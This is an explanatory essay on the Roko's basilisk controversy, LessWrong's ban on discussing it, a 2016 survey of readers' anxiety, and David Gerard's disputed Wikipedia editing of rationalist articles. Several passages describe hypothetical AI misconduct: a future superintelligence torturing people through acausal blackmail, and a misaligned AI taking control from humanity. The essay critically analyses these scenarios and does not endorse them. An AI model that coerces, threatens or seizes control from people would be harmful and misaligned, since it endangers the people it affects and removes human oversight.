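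A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a mocking paragraph about the forbidden idea to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. "Yes they really do believe that," the editor wrote, apparently inferring this from Yudkowsky's reaction. Gerard later started a separate article on the basilisk. He said that LessWrong readers who were obsessed with the idea, even though they knew it was silly, had been emailing him because they couldn't discuss it on the forum. Answering them one by one took too much time, and the emails stopped after the article appeared.

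The article supports this explanation. Between the jokes, it has a long section for worried readers, with refutations and advice about finding a therapist. The editors also make a more careful claim than their colleague did, writing that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky considers the basilisk true, but that "they do advocate almost all of the premises that add up to it". Siggy goes further and says that LessWrong believed all of them.

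Yudkowsky did argue for some of the basilisk's premises: the possibility of superintelligence, the view that a copy of you is you, and a decision theory in which predictions matter. But he rejected three others that the argument requires: that a benevolent AI would torture people, that acausal blackmail works on people who can refuse it, and that a human can understand the AI well enough to be a target. Those three premises turn some unusual philosophy into a threat, and anyone who accepted every premise would have had to accept the conclusion.

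A cruder, popular version appeared in the online magazine *Slate* in July 2014, when David Auerbach called the basilisk "the most terrifying thought experiment of all time" and asked why techno-futurists were so "freaked out" by it. He explained that Yudkowsky feared the idea rather than the AI, but he also wrote that at least some LessWrong members believed everything the basilisk required, without showing how many. A more careful account had appeared a month earlier in the MetaFilter thread *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), where a user posted text matching RationalWiki's, including the statement that Yudkowsky didn't think the basilisk would work.

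The cruder version still appears in West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), where a blogger writes about what "terrorized all these True Believers". The post also quotes the commentator Carl Brown, who admits that some people worried about AI say they don't believe in any version of the basilisk.

When the ban ended in October 2015, LessWrong user Rob Bensinger wrote that other users had promptly rejected Roko's argument and that outsiders had mistaken the ban for agreement. He also complained that RationalWiki described the basilisk as an argument used to persuade people to donate, without giving an example of anyone using it that way, and that news sites had repeated the claim. Roko had been arguing against building the AI. By 2021 RationalWiki's editors had acknowledged that Roko wanted to point out a flaw in Yudkowsky's plan, but they still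 introduced the basilisk as a reason to give money. Siggy doesn't think it was a fundraising ploy, because if it were, Yudkowsky would have promoted it instead of banning it.

Other writers have focused more on how religious the basilisk sounds. A science blogger remarks in The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux* that most religions offer basically the same deal, and RationalWiki's editors suggest reading "God" for "artificial intelligence" and "prayer" for "acausal trade". The anthropologist Beth Singler makes the scholarly case in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018). She treats expectations about superintelligence as an example of implicit religion and asks why a community so openly hostile to religion would return to its stories. The basilisk does resemble hell, but unlike Pascal's wager, which is meant for everyone, it can threaten only people who have heard of it and accept some very specific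 ideas. The resemblance is also better evidence about Roko's post than about the forum, where most people rejected the deal.

### Anxiety and belief

The best evidence of what LessWrong's readers thought comes from a survey in 2016, six years after the post. In it, 1,606 people said whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk.

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had felt anxious about it | 142 | 8.8% |
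| Had felt anxious, but only as someone who worries about everything | 189 | 11.8% |
| Had never felt anxious about it | 1,275 | 79.4% |

RationalWiki's editors call this "non-negligible ongoing concern". That is reasonable for the 8.8%, though the question covered even a moment's unease at any time in the past. When the organisers asked for the longest time people had spent worrying, about 94% said an hour or less, including nearly half who had never worried. Only 29 people said plainly that they were worrying when surveyed.

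People can be anxious about something they don't believe, and Gerard's correspondents knew that the basilisk was silly. The survey had a separate question about whether Roko's argument was correct. Of the 1,469 people who answered, 71.8% said no and 5.1% said yes. Another 23.1% said that it was correct but its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons, so more than a quarter saw some merit in the reasoning. That gives RationalWiki's milder claim more support than LessWrong's defenders usually acknowledge.

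The 5.1% is probably too high, because a few people will say yes to almost anything in a survey. Eight of the 75 who called the argument correct had also said that they didn't know what it was. The figure could also be too low, because respondents chose to take part and people who were badly frightened may have stayed away. The 75 accounted for about 5% of reported donations to the institute, roughly in line with their numbers.

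A few people did take the idea seriously. According to RationalWiki's editors, some users tried to work out how to erase traces of themselves so that an AI couldn't copy them. Michael Anissimov, the institute's former advocacy director, told fellow neoreactionaries in 2013 that people were foolish not to take the basilisk seriously. But even the user who later argued on LessWrong that it might work began by conceding that the consensus was against it.

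### The basilisk and the case for AI risk

The usual argument that AI is dangerous, in which a machine with a badly chosen goal takes control from people, doesn't depend on anyone being simulated or receiving a threat from the future. RationalWiki's editors correctly describe this danger in the same article, writing that an AI might destroy humanity as a side effect of whatever else it was doing. In a reply to the post defending the basilisk, another LessWrong user said that most people there expect a dangerous AI to kill them rather than torture them, and called worrying about the basilisk a bad use of time.

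Brown argues that the basilisk still matters because it shows how much power rationalists attribute to superintelligence. This fairly describes what some of them imagine. But an AI could be dangerous without being able to bring back the dead, and refuting Roko's argument doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible or that people could control it.

The ban reveals more about LessWrong than the argument does. It made an obscure post famous, and by 2015 the basilisk had appeared in the webcomic *xkcd* and in a music video by the singer Grimes. The ban also hurt the people it was meant to protect. RationalWiki's editors point out that the discussions moderators deleted were mostly full of counterarguments, so anxious readers had to look for reassurance on a site that made fun of them. While the ban was in force, one user warned Yudkowsky that it made his field "look like a joke" and would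 put off scholars outside his circle, but he kept it in place for years. LessWrong, a forum devoted to clear thinking, had let its founder's first reaction become policy and was slow to change it when it plainly wasn't working.

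## Did the critics shape what Wikipedia says about LessWrong?

Yes, and Gerard did most of the shaping. According to TracingWoodgrains, whose profile of him is the fullest account of the affair, Gerard edited Wikipedia's article on LessWrong more often than anyone else and added the most to it while he was free to edit it. He partly reported what independent writers thought and partly cited work that he had helped to produce.

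The article mattered because newcomers read it. A LessWrong user named Ben recalled looking the site up on Wikipedia before reading any further, and concluding that it "fixates a weird amount on the basilisk thing". A friend of his decided that everyone there was an idiot.

### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia's volunteers are supposed to summarise reliable sources, meaning publications that editors have agreed to accept as evidence. A ban on "original research" means they can't add their own findings, so Gerard couldn't just repeat what he had written on RationalWiki.

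Editors must also represent the significant views in those sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias", according to the current neutrality policy, as quoted by Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who now criticises the site. "Proportionately" means that a view gets more space if reliable sources give it more attention, which editors call due weight. In his last draft of the policy, in January 2002, Sanger told editors to represent all sides of a dispute fairly without implying that any was correct. Under the current rule, whoever decides which sources count as reliable has a lot of control over what an article contains.

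Editors make that decision in public discussions, which can be small. About a dozen people settled on a low rating for the *Washington Free Beacon*, a conservative online newspaper, in three short discussions. Gerard wrote that if something wasn't in a reliable source, "then the real world didn't care". He took part in dozens of discussions about source ratings and made more than fifty thousand edits to remove poorly rated sources.

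He had once been more skeptical. In an early essay on Wikipedia's procedures, written largely with his friend Elizabeth Sandifer, he warned that people with an agenda could use the guideline on sources "as a bludgeon". On LessWrong he joked that anyone ever quoted in a newspaper would laugh in horror at the idea of calling newspapers reliable.

Wikipedia also has a conflict-of-interest policy, under which someone in a significant dispute with another person, on or off Wikipedia, should not edit that person's biography or other material about them. This applies more obviously to an article about Scott Alexander than to one about a website, although Gerard had quarrelled with the website's founder.

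### The basilisk section

In 2010 Gerard set up Wikipedia's LessWrong page as a redirect to the article on Yudkowsky. When LessWrong users wanted a proper article in March 2014, he warned them that "Having a Wikipedia article is a curse." A few of them wrote a short one anyway. They had a conflict of interest too, since they were describing their own forum.

*Slate* published its piece on the basilisk that July. The next day a Wikipedia administrator called Sandstein added a section about the basilisk to the article, and the day after that Gerard made minor changes. So Gerard didn't introduce the subject, and a feature in a well-known magazine was an ordinary reason for Sandstein to add it.

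He did protect the section afterwards. In 2015 he separated it again after other editors had merged it into the site's history. He cut a large block of favourable text because "a Wikipedia article should not read like publicity material", and he tried to reduce the list of related articles to a single link, to RationalWiki. He also fought to keep a statement implying that LessWrong's taboo on the basilisk had lasted five years. He lost that dispute, but put the statement back six months later.

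Gerard had the better case on the claim that LessWrong banned discussion of the basilisk for five years, because the ban formally lasted until October 2015 and moderators had deleted discussions for years. TracingWoodgrains treats the claim as a slur, because users had been discussing the basilisk before 2015. A LessWrong user made a stronger complaint, that editors would not need strong evidence to include a claim that some of Roko's readers had nervous breakdowns, but would want strong evidence to remove it.

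### Neoreaction, 2016 to 2019

At first, Wikipedia's article on LessWrong had one sentence on neoreaction, which said that the site "has also been mentioned in articles about online monarchists and neo-reactionaries". One such article, in the technology publication *TechCrunch*, remarked in passing that neoreactionaries sometimes turned up on "tech hangouts like Hacker News and Less Wrong". Even TracingWoodgrains calls that remark accurate.

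In mid-2016 an editor tried to remove the reference to neoreaction, and Gerard stopped them. The editor then tried to put the reference in context by listing subjects that LessWrong users discussed more often. Gerard asked for reliable sources on those subjects and argued that the wider world knew LessWrong for two things, neoreaction and the basilisk.

This was a defensible reading of due weight, which depends on what publications cover rather than what a forum's users discuss. But it can produce a strange article, because journalists prefer unusual topics. When someone pointed out that neoreaction wasn't popular on the site, Gerard added a survey in which fewer than 2% of users identified with it.

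That September the writer Adam Riggio reviewed *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, an essay collection by Sandifer, in an online journal of social epistemology. Gerard cited the review in Wikipedia's article on LessWrong. Over the next few years he gave neoreaction its own section, and repeatedly questioned and then deleted the survey he had added. He also replaced a source showing Yudkowsky's hostility to neoreactionaries with Riggio's review, in which Riggio wrote that Yudkowsky "counts many reactionaries among his fanbase despite finding their racist politics disgusting".

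Deleting the survey is the hardest of these edits to defend. A forum's survey of its own users is a weak source by Wikipedia's standards, but without it readers couldn't tell how few of the users were neoreactionaries.

In 2017 Gerard returned to LessWrong to discuss the Wikipedia article. He told users that being a prominent critic cited by some of the sources simply made him an expert on the subject, and he warned them about their own conflicts of interest. One user had outlined a case for keeping him away from the article, comparing him to a Pepsi director editing the page on Coca-Cola.

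The main challenge to the neoreaction section came in 2019, when one editor asked whether it was necessary and Gerard asked what was in the reliable sources. Another editor, PDVk, deleted the section, arguing that all its sources had taken their material from earlier versions of the Wikipedia article or from RationalWiki, and that Gerard was the only editor who still defended the claim. Gerard called this a conspiracy theory, asked for proof and sought help on Wikipedia's noticeboard for fringe theories, and the section stayed in the article.

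### Was the sourcing circular?

PDVk was describing circular sourcing, in which a claim passes from a wiki to an outside publication and then returns to a wiki as if it were independent evidence. LessWrong users had worried about this before. After reading an article that linked rationalists to neoreaction, one user predicted that Wikipedia would probably use it as a reliable source.

TracingWoodgrains sets out the alleged route in detail, but the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

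| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RationalWiki to Sandifer's book | Sandifer thanks Gerard for pointing out sources and cites RationalWiki's basilisk article. Gerard said he had spent six months on research, editing and publicity. | Documented |
| Sandifer's book to Riggio's review | Riggio was reviewing the book. | Documented |
| Gerard and Sandifer arranging the review | TracingWoodgrains says that they "got another friend" to write it, but gives no evidence that they asked. | Inferred |
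| Riggio's review to Wikipedia | Gerard added the citation himself. | Documented |
| The wikis to *Breitbart* and a German newspaper | TracingWoodgrains guesses that their writers relied on pages Gerard had worked on. | Inferred |

The path from RationalWiki to Wikipedia is therefore documented, and Gerard worked on both wikis and on the book in between. This seriously weakens any claim that the review was independent. But the part of RationalWiki that Sandifer is known to have cited was about the basilisk, and the disputed section was about neoreaction. Sandifer and Riggio could each have reached their own view of Yudkowsky's admirers.

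The evidence for the last step is thin. Gerard had cited a *Breitbart* article claiming that neoreaction grew out of comments on LessWrong, and a *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* article making the same connection. When TracingWoodgrains asked about them, one of the two *Breitbart* writers did not remember the context and the other did not reply. The German paper's editors said they no longer had the notes for a seven-year-old article.

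PDVk was also wrong to say that all the sources came from the wikis, or at least had no way of knowing it. *TechCrunch* had made its own observation. In June 2016, three months before Riggio's review, a writer for the website Fusion reported that LessWrong's discussions of eugenics and evolutionary psychology had attracted some neoreactionaries, and nothing connects that article to Gerard.

*Breitbart*'s claim was false whatever its source, because Yarvin started his blog in 2007, two years before LessWrong opened. He had sometimes commented on LessWrong's predecessor, Overcoming Bias, but his only post about LessWrong mocked its users. Yudkowsky wanted people to block neoreactionaries and delete their comments, and Alexander wrote a long rebuttal of their ideas.

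Michael Anissimov, a former employee of Yudkowsky's institute, was a real link between LessWrong and neoreaction. He told TracingWoodgrains that he began reading Yarvin in about 2008 or 2009, hid his interest from colleagues and spoke openly only after leaving in 2012. He then founded a neoreactionary blog called *More Right*, a play on LessWrong's name. Rationalists linked to it at first but soon distanced themselves. His account of his own past is not neutral evidence, but it fits the claim that LessWrong attracted some neoreactionaries, not the claim that it produced the movement.

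### Scott Alexander and the topic ban

Gerard's clearest conflict of interest involved Alexander. In June 2020 Alexander took down his blog, Slate Star Codex, because a *New York Times* reporter, Cade Metz, was planning to publish his full name. Alexander cited concern for his psychiatric patients and his own safety, and said he had received death threats. The day after the blog came down, Gerard started working on Wikipedia's article about Alexander, and he soon became its most active editor.

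Gerard removed most of what did not concern the dispute with the newspaper and tried to keep out articles that criticised the newspaper's decision. When other editors insisted on citing one from *National Review*, he picked out some of its less flattering lines about Alexander. He also added a citation that revealed Alexander's real name, to an obscure academic paper Alexander had published under it, and restored the citation at least six times. TracingWoodgrains believes this was a way around Wikipedia's preference for leaving out names that people want concealed.

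Alexander published his own real name in January 2021, and the newspaper ran its article three weeks later. Gerard then wrote online, "i sent Metz SO MUCH material", and added that he could see "the ghosts" of it in the published text. He also said he had encouraged Metz to use Alexander's real name. His statement shows that he supplied material, but it is only his impression that the article used it.

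On Wikipedia, someone listed criticism of the *Times* article from *Reason*, *The Hill*, Steven Pinker and others. Gerard replied that none of them was a reliable source, although *Reason*, at least, was considered one in 2024. When other editors complained about his conflict of interest, he told them to stop "casting aspersions" and to produce evidence from Wikipedia itself. But Wikipedia's policy on such conflicts explicitly covers disputes outside the site.

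The editors then voted on whether to ban Gerard from articles about Alexander. One defender argued that a conflict of interest would have to be two-sided, and another that sanctions should prevent future harm, not punish past behaviour. The ban seemed likely to fail until Wugapodes, an uninvolved administrator, asked how the community could do no more than issue a warning. Wugapodes cited what Gerard had called Alexander, Gerard's contribution to the *Times* article and a conflict of interest "obvious to anyone with eyes", and the ban passed.

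The topic ban forbade Gerard to edit about Alexander, though TracingWoodgrains writes as if it also ended his work on the LessWrong article. Gerard could still edit elsewhere on Wikipedia, including on some rationalist topics. He remained an administrator and continued removing sources, and in 2023 he added warnings to the article on another rationalist writer.

### The July 2024 investigation

Very few people outside Wikipedia followed any of this until TracingWoodgrains published the profile. TracingWoodgrains had been active in discussions around Alexander's blog, had many rationalist friends and wrote, "I can't pretend to be neutral here." The immediate prompt was Gerard's boast that he had given *The Guardian* background for a critical article about a conference TracingWoodgrains had attended.

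TracingWoodgrains interviewed dozens of people and searched three decades of archives. Gerard declined to comment, saying he couldn't see it as "any sort of productive use of my time", and suggested relying on the public records. Those records are the best part of the profile because anyone can check a Wikipedia edit. They can't show what Gerard was thinking, and TracingWoodgrains offers an explanation by presenting the whole history as a "breakup story".

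Several LessWrong readers objected to parts of the profile. One, mike_hawke, was uncomfortable with the psychologising and thought the truth could be quite different, perhaps because of events in Gerard's life that left no trace online. Another, who had known Gerard slightly on Tumblr and found him baffling, said the explanations appeared abruptly between well-documented passages. TracingWoodgrains at first defended the storytelling as a way of getting people to read about Wikipedia edits, but later accepted some of the criticism. Another reader asked whether Gerard's accusations against the magazine *Quillette* were true, because the profile attacked his judgment of sources without settling the question.

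A commenter on the EA Forum copy of TracingWoodgrains's profile, *Reliable sources the story of David Gerard*, also objected that it understated rationalists' present ties with neoreaction. The commenter cited Manifest, a conference popular with rationalists, and an afterparty connected with Yarvin. Those ties are a fair subject for criticism, but socialising in the 2020s can't show that LessWrong helped to create a movement that began in 2007.

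Oliver Habryka, whose team runs LessWrong, later credited the profile with fixing several Wikipedia articles. He thought the LessWrong article had gone from "horrendous" to "kind of reasonable".

The best defence of Gerard is that Wikipedia has to follow published sources, even when the people they describe don't like the result. One commenter under the profile argued roughly this, writing that Wikipedia "simply reflects the sources" and inherits their occasional mistakes. Another replied that this was no defence if editors could manipulate which sources counted. The defence is strong for citations of *Slate* and *TechCrunch*, but much weaker for a review of a book that Gerard had helped to research and publicise. He could have left that citation to someone with no connection to the book.

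Gerard also denied that he and his opponents were in the same position, arguing in a dispute about effective altruism that being an advocate for a fringe movement was "not symmetrical" with not being one. He had a point, since a doctor who rejects homeopathy doesn't have the same interest in an article about it as a homeopath who sells remedies. But in the same dispute he claimed that effective altruists kept rating donations to "avert Roko's basilisk" as extremely valuable. That is a caricature, and someone who believes it or likes repeating it isn't a detached judge of the movement.

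### The articles today

The quarrel resumed in 2025 over a different Wikipedia article, "Rationalist community". Habryka asked on LessWrong whether "a reasonable Wikipedia editor" could improve it, and said he wouldn't edit it himself because of his conflict of interest. He blamed "the usual RationalWiki crowd", who he said had previously been banned from such articles for bias. He named no editors, and the ban he seems to have had in mind only barred one man from editing on one subject.

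Some complaints about the text were more specific. Habryka objected to a passage about the movement's faith in "intelligent capitalists and technocrats", and to another that listed the writings of Ziz LaSota among the information hazards that rationalists thought people should suppress. A user named Viliam had never heard any rationalist propose suppressing them. Viliam also thought the editors had the history backwards when they wrote that the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit close to LessWrong, based its courses on Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* story.

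Wikipedia forbids canvassing, which means recruiting people to influence a discussion, and according to Viliam, editors used Habryka's request for help as a reason to reverse recent changes. Habryka replied that he hadn't told anyone what the article should say. He conceded that someone might accuse him of trying to recruit sympathetic voters, but he considered that argument weak. Still, the worry behind the rule is reasonable when the head of a website asks its readers for help with an article about the site.

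The article has changed since then, though not as much as its critics wanted. Its editors no longer describe rationalists as avoiding "emotionality", and now explain that Yudkowsky thinks emotions can be rational. The passages about technocrats, Ziz's writings and the *Harry Potter* courses survive in some form. The editors also attribute to a *New Yorker* writer the view that rationalists "have given safe harbor to some genuinely egregious ideas".

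By late November 2026 the LessWrong article covered the site much more broadly, including its essays, its work on AI and the 2018 redesign, a topic Gerard had once removed for lack of reliable sources. The basilisk still has a paragraph, in which the editors write that the ban lasted five years. On neoreaction, they write that LessWrong "attracted some individuals affiliated with neoreaction", that Yudkowsky strongly rejected the movement, and that only 28 of 3,060 respondents to a 2016 survey, or 0.92%, identified with it. They still cite Riggio's review, but now as evidence that Yudkowsky rejected neoreaction.
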